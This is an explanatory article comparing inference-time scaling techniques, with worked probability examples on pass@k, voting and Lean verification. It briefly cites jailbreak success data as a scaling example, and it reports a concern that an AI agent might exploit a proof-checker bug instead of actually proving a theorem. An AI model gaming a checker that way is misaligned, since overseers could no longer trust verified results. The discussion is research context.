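# Comparing inference-time scaling techniques: ranking with reward models, majority voting, oracle verification and imperfect verification

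## What are the four techniques, and how do they differ?

Inference-time scaling, also called test-time scaling or test-time compute, means using more computation when running a trained language model to get better answers, without retraining it. The model can use the extra computation to reason longer before giving a single answer, or to generate many separate answers to the same question. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) treats these as two distinct approaches. Generating many answers requires a procedure for choosing which one to return. The procedure can rank the answers with a reward model, take the most common one (majority voting), or check them one at a time with a verifier that is either infallible (oracle verification) or fallible (imperfect verification).

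### Why repeated samples differ

The model that produces the candidate answers is the generator, and a sample is one complete answer drawn at random from it. Two samples on the same question differ because a language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of inference-time methods, write the probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* as the product of these steps:

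p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor after the first depends on the tokens already drawn. A different token early in a solution can change the rest of it, so two samples can end in different final answers.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each possible token a raw score *s*, and the sampler draws tokens with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ is the temperature. If two tokens have scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at τ = 1, about 7.4 times as likely at τ = 0.5, and only about 1.6 times as likely at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, the sampler always takes the top-scoring token, so every run gives the same text and a second sample adds nothing new. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, using the same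 prompt each time and giving no sample access to the others. A positive temperature was the only source of variety.

Brown and colleagues' study shows that additional samples can be of little use when the correct ones are hard to identify. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, coverage on the MATH set of mathematics problems rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. When Brown and colleagues selected an answer by voting or with a reward model, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick call the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers the identifiability gap. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) calls the same difficulty the "selection problem" and lists it as one of two bottlenecks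 of the approach, along with the time it takes to generate so many full solutions.

### Ranking and majority voting

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, sorted the ways of choosing an answer into four categories. They posted their paper in November 2024 as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, and ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published it in 2026 as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their experiments cover only imperfect verification, and they rely mostly on earlier work for the limitations of the other three categories.

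Ranking depends on a reward model, a trained model that gives an answer a numerical score for quality or correctness. A ranker compares candidates by score and returns the best of them. The usual form is best-of-N:

1. Draw N samples.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the sample with the highest score.

Ranking is older than language models. Engineers used it to choose among candidate outputs in speech recognition and parsing. It works on any answer the reward model can process, so it can be used for summaries as well as arithmetic. The choice depends entirely on the score, which is an indirect measure of what the user wants. In Welleck and colleagues' scheme, the user has some notion of an acceptable answer, a reward function approximates that notion, and the learned score approximates the reward function.

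Stroebl and colleagues list two limitations of ranking with reward models. It stops improving as the number of samples grows, for which they cite Brown and colleagues, and it does worse than other methods, for which they cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues of reward models that write out their verdicts as text. The second limitation does not always hold. In one test in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), choosing among 32 samples with a learned score gave an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for majority voting. The test used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and the figures cover only puzzles with both right and wrong samples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the two methods performed nearly equally.

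Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, does without a second model:

1. Draw N samples.
2. Read off the final answer of each and set the reasoning aside.
3. Count how often each answer occurs.
4. Return the most frequent one.

If five samples end in 12, 12, 15, 9 and 40, majority voting returns 12. Despite the name, the winning answer only needs more votes than any other, and may have far fewer than half.

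Voting requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct programs or two good summaries almost never agree word for word, so each would get a single vote. Stroebl and colleagues therefore describe voting as having limited use on tasks without discrete answers. They add that it needs many samples when a question has many possible answers, and that it can lower accuracy on hard tasks. On a test that mixes easy and hard questions, accuracy may rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Some variants reduce these problems. One asks a language model to read all the candidates and write a final answer from them, which removes the need for exact matches. Another weights each vote by the sample's reward-model score, which combines voting with ranking.

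### Checking with a verifier

A verifier accepts or rejects each candidate on its own. Stroebl and colleagues draw the line between ranking and verification at this point: a ranker's choice depends on the other candidates, while a verifier holds each one against a criterion of correctness. Given a hundred wrong answers, a ranker returns the best-looking of them. A verifier can turn down all hundred. (The line blurs in practice, since a score with a cut-off also accepts and rejects, and writers such as Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, use "verifier" for scoring models in general.)

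The procedure that goes with a verifier is resampling, or rejection sampling:

1. Draw one sample.
2. Run the verifier on it.
3. If the verifier accepts, return the sample and stop.
4. If it rejects, go back to step 1, unless the budget has run out.

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Stroebl and colleagues give an example of a false positive from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python exercises, where one task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One generated solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Brown and colleagues found false negatives in programming-contest problems that permit several valid outputs when the test file expects one in particular.

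An oracle verifier never accepts a wrong answer. The standard example is a proof checker such as Lean, which mechanically examines every step of a formal proof. An oracle may still produce false negatives, for instance when a check times out. Stroebl and colleagues consider these a lesser problem, because the loop can keep sampling until a correct answer passes, unless the verifier rejects every correct solution to a problem. They are unsure whether that happens in practice. Their definition also assumes that the check is free. The limitation they list is that most domains have no oracle. An answer key would serve as one, and Brown and colleagues used keys to measure coverage on MATH, but a key exists only where somebody already knows the answer.

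An imperfect verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. Unit tests belong here (small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones), and so does a language model acting as judge. The loop is the same as with an oracle, but acceptance no longer guarantees a correct answer. Resampling cannot lower the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, which puts a ceiling on accuracy at any budget. The limitations in this row of the classification come from the experiments of Stroebl and colleagues themselves:

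- Among answers that pass the tests, those of weaker generators are wrong more often.
- Once an accepted error has a cost, the best number of attempts is finite and usually low.
- Code that passes wrongly also tends to be less readable.

These measurements all come from short Python tasks with human-written tests, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other domains, but the argument for a ceiling does not depend on the domain.

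| Technique | What it needs | What it returns | If every sample is wrong | Limitations listed by Stroebl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A score for each answer | The highest-scoring sample | A wrong answer | Stops improving with more samples; weaker than other methods |
| Majority voting | Final answers that can match | The most frequent answer | A wrong answer | Can hurt on hard tasks; inefficient with many possible answers; poor fit for open-ended tasks |
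| Oracle verification | A check that never accepts a wrong answer | The first accepted sample | Nothing | Unavailable in most domains |
| Imperfect verification | A check that accepts some wrong answers | The first accepted sample | A wrong answer or nothing | Accepted answers of weak generators are less reliable; few attempts are worthwhile; wrongly accepted code is of low quality |

### Fixed batches and open-ended loops

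Ranking and voting choose an answer from a fixed batch of samples. The user sets the batch size, N, and the generator produces all N samples before either method chooses. The compute required is therefore known beforehand, and the samples can be generated in parallel. Both methods always return an answer, even if every sample is bad.

With resampling, the number of samples depends on luck and the difficulty of the problem, and may range from one draw on an easy question to the whole budget on a hard one. Welleck and colleagues point out that rejection sampling is not guaranteed to terminate, so a practical system needs a cap on samples and returns nothing when it reaches that cap. Returning nothing can be better than guessing when wrong answers are heavily penalized. In the experiments of Stroebl and colleagues, a correct accepted answer earns 1 point, an attempt that ends without an accepted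 answer earns 0, and a false positive loses as many as 8 points in the harshest setting. Plain voting and plain best-of-N cannot abstain unless the designer adds that option.

Much of the enthusiasm about resampling also comes from its open-ended loop, which can in principle continue until an answer is right. Voting can't keep improving in this way, because once the most common answer is clear, further samples only confirm it.

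This contrast is not strict. A verifier can work through a batch generated beforehand, which is how Brown and colleagues ran their experiments, and voting and ranking can stop early. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* includes tests of an adaptive best-of-N, which stops drawing samples when a score passes a threshold, and an adaptive vote, which stops when the leading answer is far enough ahead. Early stopping saves samples on easy questions, but the vote still doesn't test correctness, because a common wrong answer can also build up a lead.

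### What the classification leaves out

Stroebl and colleagues consider only the gains a user can get from a finished model. They exclude the methods OpenAI used to train its o1 models, which appeared in 2024 and reason at length before answering, because those methods' gains come from training.

Stroebl and colleagues also treat critique and revision as a separate family, in which a model comments on its own draft and rewrites it. These methods refine one solution, whereas the four techniques choose among several. In Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, the model checks the facts behind its answer and corrects it, but this doesn't produce a verdict that could be used to compare two samples or decide whether to draw another. Stroebl and colleagues accept that Tree of Thoughts, also from 2023, fits their scheme, because it explores partial solutions, scores them and can mark a position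 as unsolvable.

Other surveys divide the field differently. Welleck and colleagues distinguish chained model calls, parallel generation, step-by-step search, and refinement. The four techniques compared here all belong to the parallel group or are close to it. Ji and colleagues separate repeated sampling from self-correction and tree search.

A single sample from a current model may already contain several attempts and a good deal of self-correction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that can produce a long internal chain of thought before responding, and that learn in training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Each sample still ends in one answer that is right or wrong, so the problem of choosing among samples remains.

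For agents, which are models that act through software tools, a sample is larger still. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) defines an agent's run as a sequence of text and tool results that ends in an answer or a modified workspace. Two modified workspaces will rarely be identical, so simple voting is awkward and choosing between runs depends mostly on scores and checks.

Evaluators also apply repeated attempts to models with built-in reasoning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all at high reasoning effort, with up to 999 submissions per run. In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether it was correct, which amounts to an oracle verifier. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. Repeated submission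 improved results on all five main benchmarks. Feedback on correctness mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, which has software-engineering tasks. The submissions were not independent samples, because the model could build on its earlier tries within a run, so the gains reflect both resampling and revision.

### A problem with a 0.2 chance of success

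The following example compares the four techniques using the same generator and the same problem, which has a short, definite answer. The generator's single-sample accuracy on this problem is 0.2, meaning that each sample has a 0.2 probability of being correct, and the samples are independent.

The 0.2 applies only to this one problem. A model could average 0.2 on a benchmark by always solving a fifth of the problems and never solving the rest, in which case extra samples would not help.

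With an oracle verifier that has no false negatives, success depends only on the 0.2 chance that a draw is correct and the number of draws. Majority voting also depends on how the remaining 0.8 divides among wrong answers, which could be forty different mistakes at 0.02 each or one mistake at 0.8. Ranking also depends on how often a wrong answer outscores the correct ones. With an imperfect verifier, success also depends on the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects.

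## How far can accuracy rise when every correct answer is recognised?

If a verifier accepts every correct answer and no wrong one, resampling fails on a problem only when every sample is wrong. A sample is wrong with probability 1 − p, where p is the single-sample accuracy on that problem. For independent samples these probabilities multiply, so k samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage on the problem is the remaining probability:

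pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On the problem with a 0.2 chance of success per sample, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59 with four samples and 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89 with ten. Each extra sample removes a fifth of the remaining chance of failure, so reaching 0.99 takes 21 samples.

The average number of attempts, E, also follows from p. The loop always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails and the loop starts again, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. For p = 0.2 the average is five attempts, but one in five runs ends at the first attempt and about one in nine still has no correct answer after ten.

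Success rates on problems within one benchmark can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex and the HumanEval benchmark. It shows three HumanEval problems on which a single Codex sample passes the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Sampling until one passes would take 1.1, 5.9 and 200 attempts on average. On the hardest of the three, a hundred samples would all fail 61% of the time.

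All of this assumes that each attempt starts from scratch. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues make the same assumption in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) and point out that it excludes methods in which a model reflects on earlier attempts or repairs its code after seeing it run. In those methods, p can change from one attempt to the next.

### Estimating coverage from a limited number of samples

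In an experiment p is unknown. The experimenter draws n samples on a problem, counts the c correct ones and has to estimate coverage from those two numbers. The obvious method is to put the observed share c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen and colleagues showed that this gives a biased estimate, and they used a different one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k samples drawn at random without replacement from the n are all incorrect.

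Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five samples from ten, and 56 of them miss both correct samples, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. The obvious method, which assumes each sample has a 0.2 chance of being correct, gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

If p really is 0.2, the true coverage is 0.67, but ten samples will often contain one correct answer, or three, or none, rather than two. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 0.67, while the obvious method gives 0.59. The obvious method is too low on average because the coverage curve flattens as p rises, so getting one correct answer fewer than expected lowers the estimate more than getting one extra raises it.

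Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. Estimating it for a given number of samples requires drawing at least that many per problem. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate coverage at up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For a model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred. The higher temperature made a single answer less reliable on average, but it must have raised p on some hard problems, because coverage at a hundred samples improved. A coverage curve therefore describes a model at particular sampling settings.

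### Coverage at up to 10,000 samples

Brown and colleagues carried such measurements much further in 2024. They used five tasks:

- 128 problems from GSM8K
- 128 problems from MATH
- 130 MATH problems translated into the Lean proof language, from a set called MiniF2F-MATH
- programming-contest problems from CodeContests
- SWE-bench Lite, in which a model edits a code repository to fix a real issue reported on GitHub

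The researchers drew 10,000 samples per problem on the first four benchmarks but only 250 on SWE-bench Lite, because each attempt is a whole session in which the model uses software tools to search and edit the code.

Coverage rose on every task, with one exception. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Coverage also rose for very small models, from 0.02% to 7.1% for Gemma-2B on CodeContests and from 0.27% to 57% for the even smaller Pythia-160M on MATH. The exception was the Pythia family on CodeContests, where eight models produced no correct program in 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training had included too little code.

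These models are long out of date, and the interest of the results now lies in the shape of the curves. Brown and colleagues fitted the logarithm of coverage c with a power law, log(c) ≈ ak^b, or equivalently

c ≈ exp(ak^b)

Both a and b are negative for a rising curve. Coverage is exp(a) at one sample and approaches 1 as k grows, because k^b shrinks towards zero. As a rough illustration, a curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21, and would reach about 65% at 1,000 samples.

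The law is only an approximation. Brown and colleagues describe it as less exact than the scaling laws for training, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on MiniF2F-MATH visibly depart from it. The formula also assumes that a model will eventually solve every problem, so it cannot account for a result like Pythia's zero.

Models of the same family also had coverage curves of nearly the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the number of samples. The curves differed mainly in horizontal position, so raising coverage from one level to another took about the same multiple of samples for a weak member of the family as for a strong one.

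### Why the average falls slowly when each problem falls fast

A power law is surprising here because the chance of failure on a single problem falls exponentially with the number of samples. If each sample has a probability p = 0.2 of being correct, the chance that every sample fails is 0.107 after ten samples and about one in five billion after a hundred. Under a power law, going from ten samples to a hundred reduces failures only by the same factor as going from one to ten.

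To explain this puzzle, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, re-examined Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. They also used another group's data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. The failure rate on each problem did fall exponentially. Only the average fell slowly, which they traced to the problems with very low success rates.

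The three HumanEval problems from Chen and colleagues are enough to see the effect. The table gives the chance that every sample fails.

| Samples | p = 0.9 | p = 0.17 | p = 0.005 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.995 | 0.64 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The easy problem stops affecting the average almost at once, and the middle one soon after. After that, the hardest problem determines the average. With only three problems, the average falls quickly once attempts at the hardest begin to succeed. For the slow decline to continue, the benchmark must contain progressively harder problems beyond these three.

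If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the average chance of failure after k samples is exactly 1/(k + 1). That is 1 in 11 after ten samples and 1 in 101 after a hundred, a power law with exponent −1. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, for large k, the negative logarithm of coverage falls as k^(−b) if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), and under mild conditions only if it does. Roughly, this is because k samples solve most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it, and the share of problems with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b).

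The explanation also accounts for an exception, the attempts to jailbreak Llama 3 8B, in which coverage rose faster than any power law. The attackers succeeded on every prompt within the budget, so the data had no tail of nearly impossible cases.

In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2025) derived a similar result by assuming that failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Levi fitted the formula to three models on MATH and found an exponent of about −0.35, so halving the remaining failures takes about seven times as many samples. The formula also has a parameter for the maximum coverage a model can reach, with fitted values between 0.93 and 1.

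Levi reproduced the same curves by assuming instead that all problems are equally hard but successive attempts grow more and more alike. A coverage curve alone is therefore not enough to tell whether coverage rises slowly because problems differ in difficulty or because attempts resemble each other. The problem-by-problem measurements of Schaeffer and colleagues favour differences in difficulty, because the chance that every attempt at a problem fails falls exponentially, as it should if attempts are independent.

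The tail of hard problems depends on the model's training as well as on the benchmark. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which more training data makes the failure rate fall faster with repeated attempts, up to a limit set by the difficulty of the data.

Predicting coverage at high k from a small experiment is therefore risky. A power law may hold only at large k, so a line fitted to the first hundred samples can follow a trend that later disappears. Kazdan and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of success rates from the counts of successes and failures. They spend most of the sampling budget on the problems that look hardest, because at a thousand samples it hardly matters whether an easy problem has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75. Their forecasts were closer to the results from 10,000 real samples per problem than forecasts from a fitted line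 were.

With unlimited sampling, a model solves every problem on which p is above zero. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would eventually solve every problem. But a problem with p at one in a billion needs a billion attempts on average, so in practice the sampling budget limits coverage.

### Two meanings of "oracle"

Researchers use the word "oracle" both for a checker that a user can run on a new problem and for an answer key or hidden test suite that only the experimenter has. The coverage formula is the same for both, but a user receives the correct answers only with the checker.

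Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests pick the best sample, and they noted that a programmer using autocomplete has no such tests. With a hundred samples per problem, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions produced at least one passing program for 77.5% of problems. Picking the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single sample.

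The five tasks of Brown and colleagues divide as follows.

| Task | Check behind the coverage figure | Does a user with a new problem have it? |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Answer key | No |
| MATH | Answer key | No |
| MiniF2F-MATH | Lean proof checker | Yes, once the problem is stated in Lean |
| CodeContests | Test cases hidden from the model | No, apart from examples in the problem text |
| SWE-bench Lite | Unit tests for the repository, including tests that accompany the human fix | Only the tests that existed before the fix |

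Brown and colleagues count CodeContests and SWE-bench Lite among the tasks with automatic verifiers, and they treat higher coverage there as higher performance. That is right for someone who already has a good test suite, but a developer facing a newly reported issue usually doesn't, because the tests that would confirm the fix normally still have to be written. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is therefore an upper bound on what such a developer could get from 250 attempts, and the 98.44% that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached on MATH is likewise an upper bound.

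An answer key checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a success. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that reached correct final answers on GSM8K and judged more than 90% of them sound, including most of those on problems the model rarely solved. Guessing therefore explains little of the coverage on GSM8K, but they did not run the same check on MATH.

### What false negatives cost

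A real checker may also reject some correct answers. If it rejects a share f of them, each attempt ends the loop with probability p(1 − f) instead of p, and the average number of attempts becomes 1/(p(1 − f)). If p = 0.2 and the checker rejects half of all correct answers, the loop needs ten attempts on average instead of five.

Stroebl and colleagues' view that false negatives are the lesser problem depends on having time to draw more samples. With a limit of ten samples, the same false negatives lower the chance of success from 0.89 to 0.65. The view also depends on f being below 1 for each problem. An average f of one half could mean that the checker rejects half the correct answers to every problem, which only slows the loop, or that it rejects all correct answers to half the problems, in which case no number of samples will solve those problems.

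Something close to the second case turned up in GSM8K. One problem in the sample used by Brown and colleagues had a wrong answer in the key, and it was the only problem on which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never scored a success in 10,000 attempts. (Strictly speaking, a key with a mistake in it is no longer an oracle, since it also accepts a wrong answer.)

### What a proof checker certifies

Among the checks in the table, only Lean comes close to an oracle that a user can run on new problems. Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems, and its kernel, a small trusted program, checks the proofs. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof, how many failed attempts came before it, or whether anyone can follow it.

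The kernel is software and can contain bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. The standard precaution is to export a proof and run it through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to all share the same bug. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof of reliability, out of fear that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not yet seen an agent try that without being asked to.

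No kernel can determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

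In that example the mistake would do little harm, because no proof of a false statement can pass and a resampling loop would exhaust its budget. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, since the loop can return a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Lean is an oracle for whether a proof establishes a given formal statement, but it can produce false positives when used to judge whether the proof establishes the intended theorem.

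Mismatches between a paper and its Lean code are not rare. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a proof "checks in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

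Comparing the two statements can be hard work. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, announced by the company Axiom, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem. The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the proof's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

Proof checkers used to be practical for few problems because people had to write the formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, as Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Four days later OpenAI released a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid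 flow with a Lean proof attached. Brown and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that translating informal problems into Lean could allow more of them to be checked. This is now practical for much of mathematics, so it matters more that the translated statement is accurate.

The Riemann hypothesis put all of this to the test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

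1. The formal statement is the right one.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

There was little of the usual doubt about the statement, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal version of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis written for the library well before there was a proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's version.

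Other mathematicians ran their own checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that a second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems it depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the second kernel checked the full proof in less than half an hour.

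The certification is strong evidence that a checker can certify a proof far too long for anyone to read. However, it covers only the finished proof and does not count failed attempts, so it gives no success rate to plot on a coverage curve. It also does not show that the proof was found by resampling.

The proof was also certified well before it was explained. The day after the communities' statement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page second draft of a guide to the proof, written with help from three AI systems. The draft reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in classical terms but had not yet proved any of them outright.

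## When does majority voting find the right answer, and when does it settle on a wrong one?

For most questions people ask a language model, no tool can verify the answer the way a proof checker verifies a proof. Majority voting doesn't need one, because it treats agreement among samples as evidence of correctness. This works as long as correct solutions converge on one answer and mistakes are spread across different answers.

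### Self-consistency and its first results

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) made majority voting a standard technique for language models. At the time, researchers usually put a few worked solutions in the prompt so that the model would write out its own steps, then generated one solution per question with greedy decoding (sampling at temperature zero). Wang, Wei and colleagues instead sampled 40 solutions per question and returned the most frequent final answer.

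Majority voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, then Google's largest model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The gain was smaller on the science questions of ARC-challenge, where the model was already good (85.2% to 88.7%). It was also smaller for UL2-20B, which was very weak on GSM8K (4.1% to 7.3%).

Most of the improvement usually came from the first five or ten samples. Part of it only recovered the accuracy lost by using random sampling instead of greedy decoding. On AQuA, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with a single random sample, and 24.9% with a vote among five samples.

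The researchers also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. They suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. Later work found this signal less reliable on hard questions.

### The vote converges on the most common answer

As the number of samples grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches the probability that the generator produces it. A large enough vote therefore returns the generator's most probable final answer, right or wrong. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly this happens. If the most probable answer leads the runner-up by a margin γ, and the generator can produce m different answers, then K votes return the leader with probability at least

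1 − (m − 1) × exp(−Kγ²/2)

The margin enters as a square, so halving it quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee.

Majority voting can be reliable even when the generator is wrong four times out of five, if its errors are spread over many different answers. On the problem with a 0.2 chance of success per sample, suppose the other 0.8 is split evenly among forty wrong answers, at 0.02 each. The correct answer then leads each of them by 0.18. The bound guarantees 95% reliability at 413 votes, but about 40 are enough.

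Now suppose one mistake has probability 0.3 and the remaining 0.5 is spread thinly over many other wrong answers. Voting then settles on the common mistake, but slowly. With 40 votes, the correct answer still wins nearly a fifth of the time, about the same as the 0.2 chance that a single sample is correct. With 400 votes, it wins about once in 500 attempts. Coverage rises with more samples, and 40 samples almost certainly include at least one correct answer.

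Majority voting can only be as accurate as the share of questions on which the most common answer is right, a limit Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. In one set of logs with 256 attempts per problem, at least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 45%.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

On a single question with two possible answers, adding votes either always helps or always hurts. But Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that average accuracy over a benchmark can change direction as votes are added. They call a question easy if the correct answer is more probable than every wrong one, and hard if some wrong answer is more probable. With unlimited votes, accuracy equals the share of easy questions.

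Suppose a benchmark has two possible answers per question, and a sample is correct with probability 0.9 on 70% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 30%.

| Votes | Easy questions (p = 0.9) | Hard questions (p = 0.4) | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.786 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.290 | 0.785 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.700 |

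The table skips even numbers because they add nothing here. If a coin toss settles ties, six votes are exactly as accurate as five.

The shape follows from what two extra votes can do. Suppose 2n + 1 votes are in. Two more can change the result only if the vote is as close as possible:

- The correct answer trails by one vote, and both new votes are correct. This has probability C(2n+1, n) × pⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ × p².
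- The correct answer leads by one vote, and both new votes are wrong. This has probability C(2n+1, n+1) × pⁿ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − p)².

The two binomial coefficients are equal. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change in accuracy:

change = C(2n+1, n+1) × [p(1 − p)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2p − 1)

The last factor determines whether accuracy rises or falls with more votes. It rises if p is above one half and falls if p is below. The factor p(1 − p) determines how quickly the changes shrink. It is 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.24 on the hard ones, so the gains shrink much faster than the losses. Going from one vote to three, the easy questions add 0.0504 to the benchmark's accuracy and the hard ones subtract 0.0144, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. Each further pair of votes multiplies that ratio by 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. The ratio is 1.3 going from three votes to five and 0.49 going from five to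 seven, so the benchmark's accuracy starts to fall after five votes.

In general, let α be the share of easy questions, and let p₁ and p₂ be the single-sample accuracies on easy and hard ones. The first pair of extra votes helps if

α / (1 − α) > p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₁)(2p₁ − 1)]

In the example, the right-hand side is 2/3, so the threshold for α is 0.4. What happens afterwards depends on which group of questions is further from one half.

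| | α above the threshold | α below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions further from one half (p₁ + p₂ > 1) | Rises, then falls | Falls throughout |
| Hard questions further from one half (p₁ + p₂ < 1) | Rises throughout | Falls, then rises |

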